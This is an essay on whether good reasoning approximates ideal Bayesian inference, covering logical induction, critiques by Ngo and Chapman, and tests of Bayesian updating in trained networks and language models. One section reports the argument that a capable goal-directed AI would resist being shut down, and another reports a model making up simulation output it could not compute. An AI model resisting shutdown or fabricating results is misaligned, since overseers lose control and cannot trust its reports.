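"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if it's true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements and the reasoner posts new prices. Traders are algorithms that buy and sell at those prices, with running time at most polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

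Suppose a program will output either 0 or 1, and the reasoner prices both outcomes at 70 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.40 and will owe at most $1. Repeating this every day would earn unlimited money, so a logical inductor has to correct such prices eventually, even if nobody has run the program yet.

Garrabrant and colleagues build one by combining all the possible traders into a single trader, with a limit on how much each can lose. Every day, their algorithm searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no money. They prove that the prices eventually settle down, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. They also prove that the final prices obey the probability axioms. If there's no fast way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n.

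Whether this extends or replaces the Bayesian picture depends on what you consider essential to that picture. The criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, and the inductor's conditional probabilities approximately satisfy Bayes' theorem. But its prices can be incoherent on any given day, and they change through trading, not by multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) themselves call the way the inductor updates "not very transparent".

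Logical induction raises a difficulty for the strong claim. The ideal Bayesian gives every statement about a digit of π a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner that can't compute the digit can reasonably give each possible value a probability of 10%, but you couldn't learn that by studying the ideal Bayesian, which already knows the digit.

It's also far from practical. No computable formula gives the time a logical inductor will take to become confident of a theorem, because such a formula would let you decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. Researchers mostly value it as theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026), for example, suggests that a program could use such prices to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it, before finding a proof either way.

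### Approximation is hard too

Exact Bayesian inference soon becomes impossible even without mathematical puzzles. With 300 yes-or-no variables there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers avoid listing them all by using belief networks, which are diagrams that record which variables directly depend on which.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for every network would also give fast solutions to a large class of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Logic puzzles show why. If you set each unknown in a logic puzzle by tossing a fair coin, the probability of solving it is above zero only if a solution exists. Anyone who can calculate that probability can therefore tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

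Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation doesn't generally help. Guaranteeing an answer within any fixed margin smaller than 0.5 is also NP-hard, and a margin of 0.5 is trivial because always answering 0.5 achieves it.

These results concern the worst case, and many real networks are much easier. They don't refute the strong claim, which is only that methods work when they approximate the ideal, but they do mean that a mind can't count on approximating it on every problem. It needs problems with a convenient structure, and that structure will be part of the explanation for its success.

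### Is the ideal a different kind of thing?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the ideal is a poor guide to real thinking. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he describes a giant lookup table that lists the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years. The table would behave like a perfect superintelligence for that long, but it would do nothing like reasoning, so you wouldn't study it to understand intelligence.

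Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian is similar. To include every way the universe could be, it has to list all possible computer programs. To update on evidence, it has to run each program's simulated universe up to the moment the evidence appears. Ngo doesn't consider this thinking at all, even if real thinking would reach the same answers with unlimited computing power.

Yudkowsky also shows that copying the ideal can be a mistake. An ideal Bayesian never changes its mind because of old evidence, since it has already drawn every conclusion that evidence supports. It also gains nothing by making predictions in advance. People miss implications and fool themselves with hindsight, so they should reconsider old evidence and make predictions in advance.

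One commenter used the comparison with the Carnot engine, which a good designer of car engines should know about. Likewise, reading about optics won't improve your eyesight, but it may help you work out that a line that looks bent is really straight. Another commenter pointed out sarcastically that Ngo's argument would also rule out thermodynamics, which describes the limit of infinitely many particles. A third answered that limits don't always help and that each new use needs checking. For instance, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are useless in practice.

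The most concrete defence came from a programmer who had worked on a large company's spelling checker. The programmer realised that its tangled code amounted to multiplying a prior by evidence, and that two exponents in the formula differed for no good reason. The unequal exponents had seemed to work only because some of the test data was also in the training data. Fixing this improved the checker considerably. The exponents ended up equal, but not equal to 1 as in Bayes' rule, so the ideal helped to find the mistake but did not give the final values.

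I think the commenters are right that an unreachable ideal can be useful. This supports the middle claim, since looking for Bayes-structure led to the discovery of a real bug. Ngo later agreed that he hadn't properly rebutted Yudkowsky's statement that approximations work to the extent that they approach the ideal, and he replaced the quotation. His argument weakens the strong claim as a guide to how minds work, but it doesn't show that it is false.

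### Probability and relationships between objects

David Chapman, the critic Yudkowsky was partly answering in 2018, argues that the ideal would fall short even with unlimited computing power. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on his site Meaningness, he says that probability extends only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which treats each statement as a single unit. Predicate logic also represents the structure within statements, using "for all" and "there exists" to describe relationships between objects.

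Chapman uses the example of the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests make it 99% likely that Arthur is Edward's father, 99% likely that Harold is, and only 1% likely that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Chapman says this should change our belief about vertebrates in general, but that probability theory doesn't cover this kind of reasoning from specific facts to generalities.

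In this example, though, the probability axioms give a fairly precise answer. If the three figures rest on the same evidence, the chance that at least one of those conclusions is wrong is at most 1% + 1% + 1%. So the probability that Edward has two fathers is at least 97%, and the probability that the generalisation is true is at most 3%. *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a rebuttal of Chapman's essay, argues more broadly that Chapman never gives a specific problem that probability gets wrong, and that his objections are mostly about notation and ambiguous English.

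The best general reply is *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012), which proves that coherent priors exist over every sentence of a logic richer than Chapman's, and that evidence can confirm universal claims under these priors. Under them, the probability of "all ravens are black" is the limit of the probability that the first n ravens are black, as n grows. Haim Gaifman introduced this condition in 1964, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that it holds automatically if the language has a name for every object in a fixed domain.

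For example, a reasoner might give "all ravens are black" a probability of 10% and spread the other 90% evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens. After 99 observed ravens, all black, the probability of the claim rises to about 92%. After 9,999, it's 99.9%. If the reasoner had used only the even spread, the claim's probability would have started at zero and stayed there.

So probability can handle such statements once you attach it to a logical language, contrary to what Chapman claims, though he can fairly say that the logic then provides much of that ability. Hutter and colleagues have supplied the ideal that the strong claim needs, a prior that is coherent, confirms universal claims in this way and rules out nothing that logic leaves open. But as Garrabrant and colleagues report, nobody can compute even ever-better approximations to such a prior. Logical inductors are computable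 because they give up the guarantee about universal claims.

### Models that are only partly true

Chapman also asks where models come from. You can use probability theory to weigh the claim "every vertebrate has one father", but not to come up with the idea of a father. This point is central to Ngo's second critique in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). He says that most of the work in science goes into constructing models, and that if every physics PhD had contributed just one bit of evidence on how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have unified them long ago.

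Ngo also rejects the assumption that every belief is either true or false. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere's surface is exactly the same distance from its centre. Together, these imply the absurd conclusion that there are no mountains. Similarly, Newton's mechanics is false, but closer to the truth than Aristotle's. Ngo thinks we should judge whole models by how close they are to the truth, although he admits he can't define this closeness. He sees Bayesian reasoning as the special case where somebody has already written down all the hypotheses and exactly one of them is completely true.

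According to the top comment on the essay, by johnswentworth, a vague statement needs a clearer interpretation, not a degree of truth. If a shop is described as "500 metres away", it is useful to ask how many metres off that figure might be. Similarly, it is true of the Earth that "every point on the surface is within half a percent of the same distance from the centre", even though there are mountains.

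That reply works for the examples, but somebody still has to decide which kinds of error matter, and johnswentworth agrees that Bayesianism gives little guidance on how to decide. Gelman and Shalizi objected, much as Ngo does, to assuming that one of your models is true. These objections count against the strong claim, but not the weak one, because a scientist who invents a better model has improved an inference in a way that no calculation over the old models would reproduce. Yudkowsky can say that the ideal prior already contained the new model, but that doesn't explain how the scientist found it.

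### Does a brain that takes a few samples approximate Bayes?

Cognitive scientists have built many Bayesian models of how people think. The philosopher Arnon Levy argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023) that these models couldn't show that we are Bayes-rational even if they fitted the data perfectly, because in nearly all of them the brain approximates the Bayesian calculation.

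He looks at models of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In the best-known model, people run a rough simulation of the physics, with some uncertainty about where the blocks are, to see whether the tower falls. A statistician would run the simulation many times, but in this model people use "only one or a few samples", which its designers estimated at three to seven.

This can produce serious mistakes. Suppose a tower has a 50% chance of falling, and a 40% chance of falling with the red blocks landing in front. If you estimate each chance from three separate simulations, about a quarter of the time you'll rate the second outcome as more likely than the first, though logically it can't be. With 1,000 simulations each, this would happen only a few times in a million. People do make this mistake about falling blocks, but the modellers explain it differently, supposing that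 people simulate only part of the scene.

Levy says that a method counts as an approximation if someone deliberately uses it as a substitute that takes less computation, or if it comes very close to the right answer. Neither is usually true of these models. Some researchers reply that the brain makes rational use of limited resources. Levy thinks this reply changes the question from whether our beliefs fit the evidence to whether our thinking is worth the effort.

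Levy is right that a Bayesian model fitting the brain doesn't mean the brain reasons well, but Yudkowsky never said that people are Bayes-rational. The sampling example even fits the strong claim, since the estimates approach the exact answer as the number of simulations grows.

The resource argument matters more for minds with little time. If a tower has a 70% chance of falling, a Bayesian who knows this will bet that it falls and be right 70% of the time. Someone who bets on the result of a single simulation will be right 58% of the time, and betting on the majority of three raises that to 61%. The first simulation improves on a coin toss by eight percentage points and the next two add only three more, so it may be best to stop at one when time is short.

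### Simple rules as extreme priors

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer advocates rules that ignore most of the available information. To guess which of two cities is larger, you might use a few cues, such as whether each city is a capital or has a major football team. With "tallying", you count the cues in favour of each city, giving them equal weight. With "take-the-best", you check the cues from most to least reliable and decide using the first one that distinguishes the cities. Such rules sometimes predict new cases better than linear regression, which uses all the data to weight the cues. This looks like a counterexample to the strong claim, because an ideal Bayesian never discards information.

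Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that Bayesian models reduce to the heuristics tallying and take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong.

Tallying is the easier one to follow. Suppose you know that two cues both point in the right direction, and the data alone suggest weights of 3 and 1, each with an independent error of variance 1. Your prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, so it says that both weights are positive and probably small. Narrowing the curve makes the prior stronger. The posterior means are:

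| Standard deviation of the full bell curve | First weight | Second weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.97 | 1.28 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.79 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 1.1 |

Both weights shrink, but only their ratio affects which city you choose. As the prior gets stronger, the ratio approaches 1 and the cues count equally, which is tallying. For take-the-best, Parpart and her colleagues used a prior that discounts the overlap between cues. When that prior is strongest, the model weights each cue by how well it predicts on its own.

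Each model therefore gives a range of methods, with ordinary regression at one end and a simple rule at the other. In all the simulations, priors of medium strength predicted better than either extreme. The researchers concluded that simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, and that giving some information less weight is better than ignoring it.

This is the strongest case for looking for Bayes-structure. The researchers used the Bayesian reading to improve the rules, and the improvement worked. The flat-prior reading of least squares mostly failed that test. This case supports the middle claim and removes an apparent counterexample to the strong one.

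But the analysis doesn't establish the strong claim for minds with limited computing power, because it deliberately leaves out the time and computation that thinking takes. How strong the prior should be also depends on the problem, and working that out takes data and calculation. Someone with ten seconds to compare two cities may still do best by counting the cues that favor each one.

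## What has the claim been used to argue about AI, and what do trained networks show?

Yudkowsky's essay also laid groundwork for a view of artificial intelligence. *Lawful Intelligence*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Grognor, lists it among the preliminaries to a series arguing that intelligence is "a manifestation of Order rather than Chaos". On this view, even creativity works by mathematical regularities. A startling chess move can seem to break the principles of good play, but it is good only because of what follows from it on the board.

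### Logic, networks and mathematical law

Yudkowsky was arguing against a popular story about the history of AI. For decades, researchers built programs that reasoned by formal logic, and none became generally intelligent. Some people concluded that intelligence isn't logical, and that neural networks would succeed because they gave up rules and imitated the brain.

In an essay on logic, Yudkowsky replied that the logical programs had done very little of the thinking. Given "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", such a program produces "Socrates is mortal". A person has already distinguished Socrates from his surroundings and decided that "human" is a useful category. The program's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the rest of thinking follows mathematical laws.

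Logic also suits only some problems. Engineers can use a million-step proof to check a computer chip because each step preserves truth. If each step instead relies on a new premise that is true 999 times in 1,000, the premises will all be true 99% of the time for ten steps, 37% of the time for a thousand, and almost never for a million.

A burglar alarm poses a problem of this less certain kind. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen independently on one day in 1,000, and either one always sets off the alarm, but nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is about 50%. If you then learn that there was an earthquake, the chance of a burglary falls back to 0.1%. Probability theory allows this kind of revision without modification. In ordinary logic, a new premise never invalidates a conclusion, and researchers spent years trying to modify logic to change that.

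Yudkowsky thought that neural networks were at least as mathematical as logic. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training uses calculus to nudge each number in the direction that reduces the error. He added that the failure of logical AI was no evidence for networks, because even ten thousand failures don't show what will work.

So neither the failure of logic-based AI nor the success of networks that nobody understands refutes the view that intelligence is lawful. That defence is fair, but it means these outcomes don't support the view either. Supporting it requires showing which law a particular network follows.

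### A network unit that applies Bayes' rule

In a 2008 essay, reprinted on Read the Sequences as *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Yudkowsky gave the example of a single unit in a neural network. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to get a number between 0 and 1. With the right weights, this calculation is exactly Bayes' rule.

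Suppose a unit estimates the probability that an object is human from two clues, starting from even odds. The first clue is present in 80% of humans and 20% of other objects, a likelihood ratio of 4. The second is present in 75% of humans and 25% of other objects, a ratio of 3. If both are present, Bayes' rule gives odds of 1 × 4 × 3, or 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13 (about 0.92).

The unit adds where Bayes' rule multiplies, so its weights have to be logarithms: log₂ 4 = 2 bits and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The total is 3.58 bits, which the logistic curve turns into 1/(1 + 2^−3.58), again 12/13. If the second clue is absent, its input is −1 and the total drops to 0.42 bits, a probability of 0.57.

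This works only if the clues are independent both among humans and among other objects, which Yudkowsky says usually isn't quite true. If the second clue repeated the first, a unit that gave each a weight of 2 bits would output 94% when the right answer is 80%. If its weights were random, its output would be meaningless.

Yudkowsky guessed that logistic units often work well partly because they bring in some Bayesian reasoning without the designers noticing. He also predicted that this sort of algorithm, "if it works, will turn out to have Bayesian structure". This prediction applies the middle claim to neural networks. Logistic units show that a network can have such structure, but not that training will produce it.

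### From accurate beliefs to coherent goals

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, the critic of strong Bayesianism, debated how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky complained that his readers "did not really get Bayesianism as thermodynamics", and he made a similar argument about planning. He said that behaviour such as humans finding food in very different surroundings works only to the extent that it approximates consequentialism, meaning choosing actions for their results.

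The ideal agent here maximises expected utility. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could solve many novel problems to weigh outcomes in roughly this way. He thought this would make it hard to build a highly capable AI that also lets people shut it down. In his view, someone who hopes to escape the problem by leaving out explicit utilities is like an inventor who says that thermodynamics doesn't apply because the engine isn't a Carnot engine.

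Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. He said that people easily overrate a theory that fits data they already have, and that falsifiable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions seem unimpressive because they are already common sense, such as that people will look for another way to make money if you ban one. He also pointed to the Apollo programme, in which creatures that evolved to run around the savannah went to the moon. But he admitted that he was less certain than he would be in a debate about thermodynamics, which he would end by calling the proposal a perpetual motion machine.

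In later comments, Yudkowsky said that a theory like probability is a different kind of thing from a theory of gravity, and that nobody asks calculus to predict a new planet by itself. He thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was well defined outside a few artificial problems.

One commenter offered a testable prediction. If a bacterium can turn nutrient A into B and B back into A, and the round trip wastes energy, it shouldn't run both reactions at once. If it does, biologists should find some hidden benefit. Another commenter worried that supporters could explain away any failed prediction by assuming such a benefit. The first commenter replied that if biologists looked for a benefit and found none, this would count heavily against the theory.

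Ngo's demand was reasonable, and Yudkowsky's own question is a good way to meet it. Experiments can refute the claim that a particular network comes close to ideal reasoning, even though they can't refute a theorem about the ideal itself.

Even if every accurate mind has Bayes-structure, it doesn't follow that capable agents pursue goals coherently. A weather program can give a perfect Bayesian probability of rain without preferring any outcome, and you could attach any rule for acting to its forecasts, including tossing a coin. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued in the opposite direction, from coherent choice to probabilities. He argued that an agent that doesn't weigh possible futures consistently can lose money and get nothing in return, so coherent choice requires something like probabilities.

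Researchers who test language models also distinguish the two. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, warn that a good Bayesian updater would behave like an expected-utility maximiser if it also had coherent preferences. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent could hold the beliefs it reports even if they aren't fully consistent with probability theory.

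Yudkowsky made a separate argument about planning. Ngo had imagined a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would be very close to a dangerous one, because somebody could present the real situation to it as a hypothetical. That may be right, but the danger comes from the ability to plan, not from accurate beliefs.

### Would training produce Bayesian predictions anyway?

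Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. According to *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), it is well known that a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of cases in the training data would get the lowest average penalty.

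Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time and the other half land heads 20% of the time. Each training sequence comes from tossing one of these coins repeatedly. After one head, a Bayesian is 80% sure that the coin favours heads, so the chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A network could learn to predict 68% without representing coins, because 68% of the training sequences that start with a head continue with another. The average penalty is 0.90 bits for predicting 68%, 0.96 bits for predicting 80% and 1 bit for predicting 50%.

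The extra penalty always equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the prediction is from the Bayesian one. A network in this setting therefore succeeds exactly to the extent that its predictions approximate the Bayesian ones, so the strong claim is true here. But this holds only for this penalty and for data like the training data. The "good" prior comes from the training mix, so a network trained on one bag of coins may do badly with another.

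The weak claim fits trained networks even more easily. A network starts with random weights and gets its information about the world from the training data, which is its evidence. After training, its weights hold that information, much as an animal's genes hold inherited information.

But the theorem is only about the best possible predictions. It doesn't show that training will find them, or that a network that finds them does any inference, since a large enough table of frequencies would predict just as well.

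### What small networks learn

Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed tasks that a network couldn't solve by memorising. In one, each sequence used a new random matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs and revealed it one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, and the network trained on only 100,000. A Bayesian rules out each output once it has appeared. After ten pairs, it gives each of the ten remaining outputs a probability of 10%, so the entropy is 3.32 bits.

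They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 2.7 million adjustable numbers. In this task and in one that involved tracking a changing hidden state, its entropy matched the exact answer to within about a thousandth of a bit. The error of a simpler network of similar size was orders of magnitude larger. On a separate test of recalling which of 16 cues went with which target, the transformer made no mistakes, while an LSTM, an older design with a fixed-size memory, did no better than chance. Training rewarded Bayesian predictions similarly in all these networks, but only some had a design that let them learn to make such predictions.

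*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests whether a transformer can also work out which kind of rule a sequence follows. In half the sequences, the rule shifted every number from 0 to 15 by the same amount, wrapping round at the end. In the other half, it matched the numbers at random. If the first two pairs fit the same shift, the likelihood ratio in favour of a shift is 15, so the probability of a shift is 94%. A third pair that fits raises the probability to 99.5%.

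With ordinary numbers, the network's entropy was off by only 0.12 bits on average. The researchers then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols that changed in every sequence, and supplied a key to their order. The average error rose to 1.28 bits, and the failure persisted in a network 112 times larger. An ideal Bayesian would give the same answer whatever the symbols were. The network also succeeded when the arbitrary symbols stayed the same throughout training, so it needed symbols with stable meanings.

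The network did handle changing symbols when the rule involved no arithmetic. For example, on a rule that swaps symbols in pairs, it came within 0.01 bits of the Bayesian answer.

These failures don't contradict the middle claim, because the networks that weren't Bayesian also did badly at the task. But the failures show that training a network, even a large one, to reduce prediction error doesn't guarantee Bayes-structure.

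*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for such structure inside a transformer trained on data from a process with three hidden states. You can plot an observer's probabilities for the three states as a point in a triangle, and the points that Bayesian updating can reach form a fractal. The researchers found a flat projection of the network's internal activity that closely resembled this fractal. This is the most direct support for the middle claim, since it locates Bayesian information in one part of the mechanism, but on its own it doesn't show that the network uses that information to make its predictions.

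An earlier paper, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It studied agents with memory trained on many prediction and gambling tasks. The trained agents behaved much like ideal Bayesian agents, and one type could approximately simulate the other's computation. The gambling agents did pursue a goal, but their training had rewarded them for it.

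*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt by using Bayesian inference to identify the hidden concept the examples share. The paper showed that this kind of learning occurs when the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes with hidden states, which real text only loosely resembles.

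### How language models update

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on an invented science. A model had to identify which of eight fictional protein classes a sample belonged to, using six rounds of experiments. It received the prior probabilities and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods.

Without written reasoning, every model ended up assigning the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With written reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Google's Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian's performance. In a harder version where the likelihoods had no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed but had no way to run one, so it made up the output. When it could run Python code,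 it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

A model that writes out Bayes' rule is doing what a statistician does, so its success is weak evidence about hidden Bayes-structure. The experiment is also a weak test of the strong claim, because no method can beat the ideal Bayesian on average in this task. The results from newer models without reasoning are more informative, because these models often identified the right class but gave it far too much or too little probability. When only the right guess matters, a method can succeed even if its probabilities are well off, so its success doesn't depend exactly on how closely it approximates the Bayesian calculation.

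Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, in the models' forecasts of real events. When they asked about related events in separate chats, they could usually build one in more than half the cases. When they asked in the same chat, this fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma. The models didn't keep one coherent set of probabilities across chats, though they could be coherent within a single chat.

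Imran and colleagues tested how models that had only learned to predict text update on evidence. For example, they measured how much a statement about someone's reading tastes changed the odds that the person's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They compared this change with the one Bayes' rule predicts, which is the likelihood ratio implied by the model's own probabilities. Across five families of models, the correlation between actual and predicted updates rose with model size.

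| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 76% |

All the models also updated too little. For the larger Llama model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by about three. This looks a lot like Yudkowsky's description of a mind that processes evidence inefficiently but in the right direction. However, the test compares a model only with itself, so a model that was wrong about what Austen's readers like could still get a perfect score.

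The comparison is useful even though the models are only roughly Bayesian. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that knowing where a system deviates from a Bayesian model can be valuable, and here the comparison showed that the models underreact. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure in games where players have incomplete information. The models' updating was approximately Bayesian at first but got worse as the games went on.

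Another test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. In the coin example, the forecast after one head is 68%. A second head would raise it to 76.5%, and a tail would lower it to 50%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is the current 68%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) checked whether language models' predictions had this property as the models extended sequences of data. With coin tosses, most models passed the test on short stretches but deviated significantly on longer ones. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. These failures count against the idea that language models are Bayesian in general, though the models may still approximate Bayesian prediction on text more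 like their training data.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. When the researchers started it off with five answers it had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove there is one.
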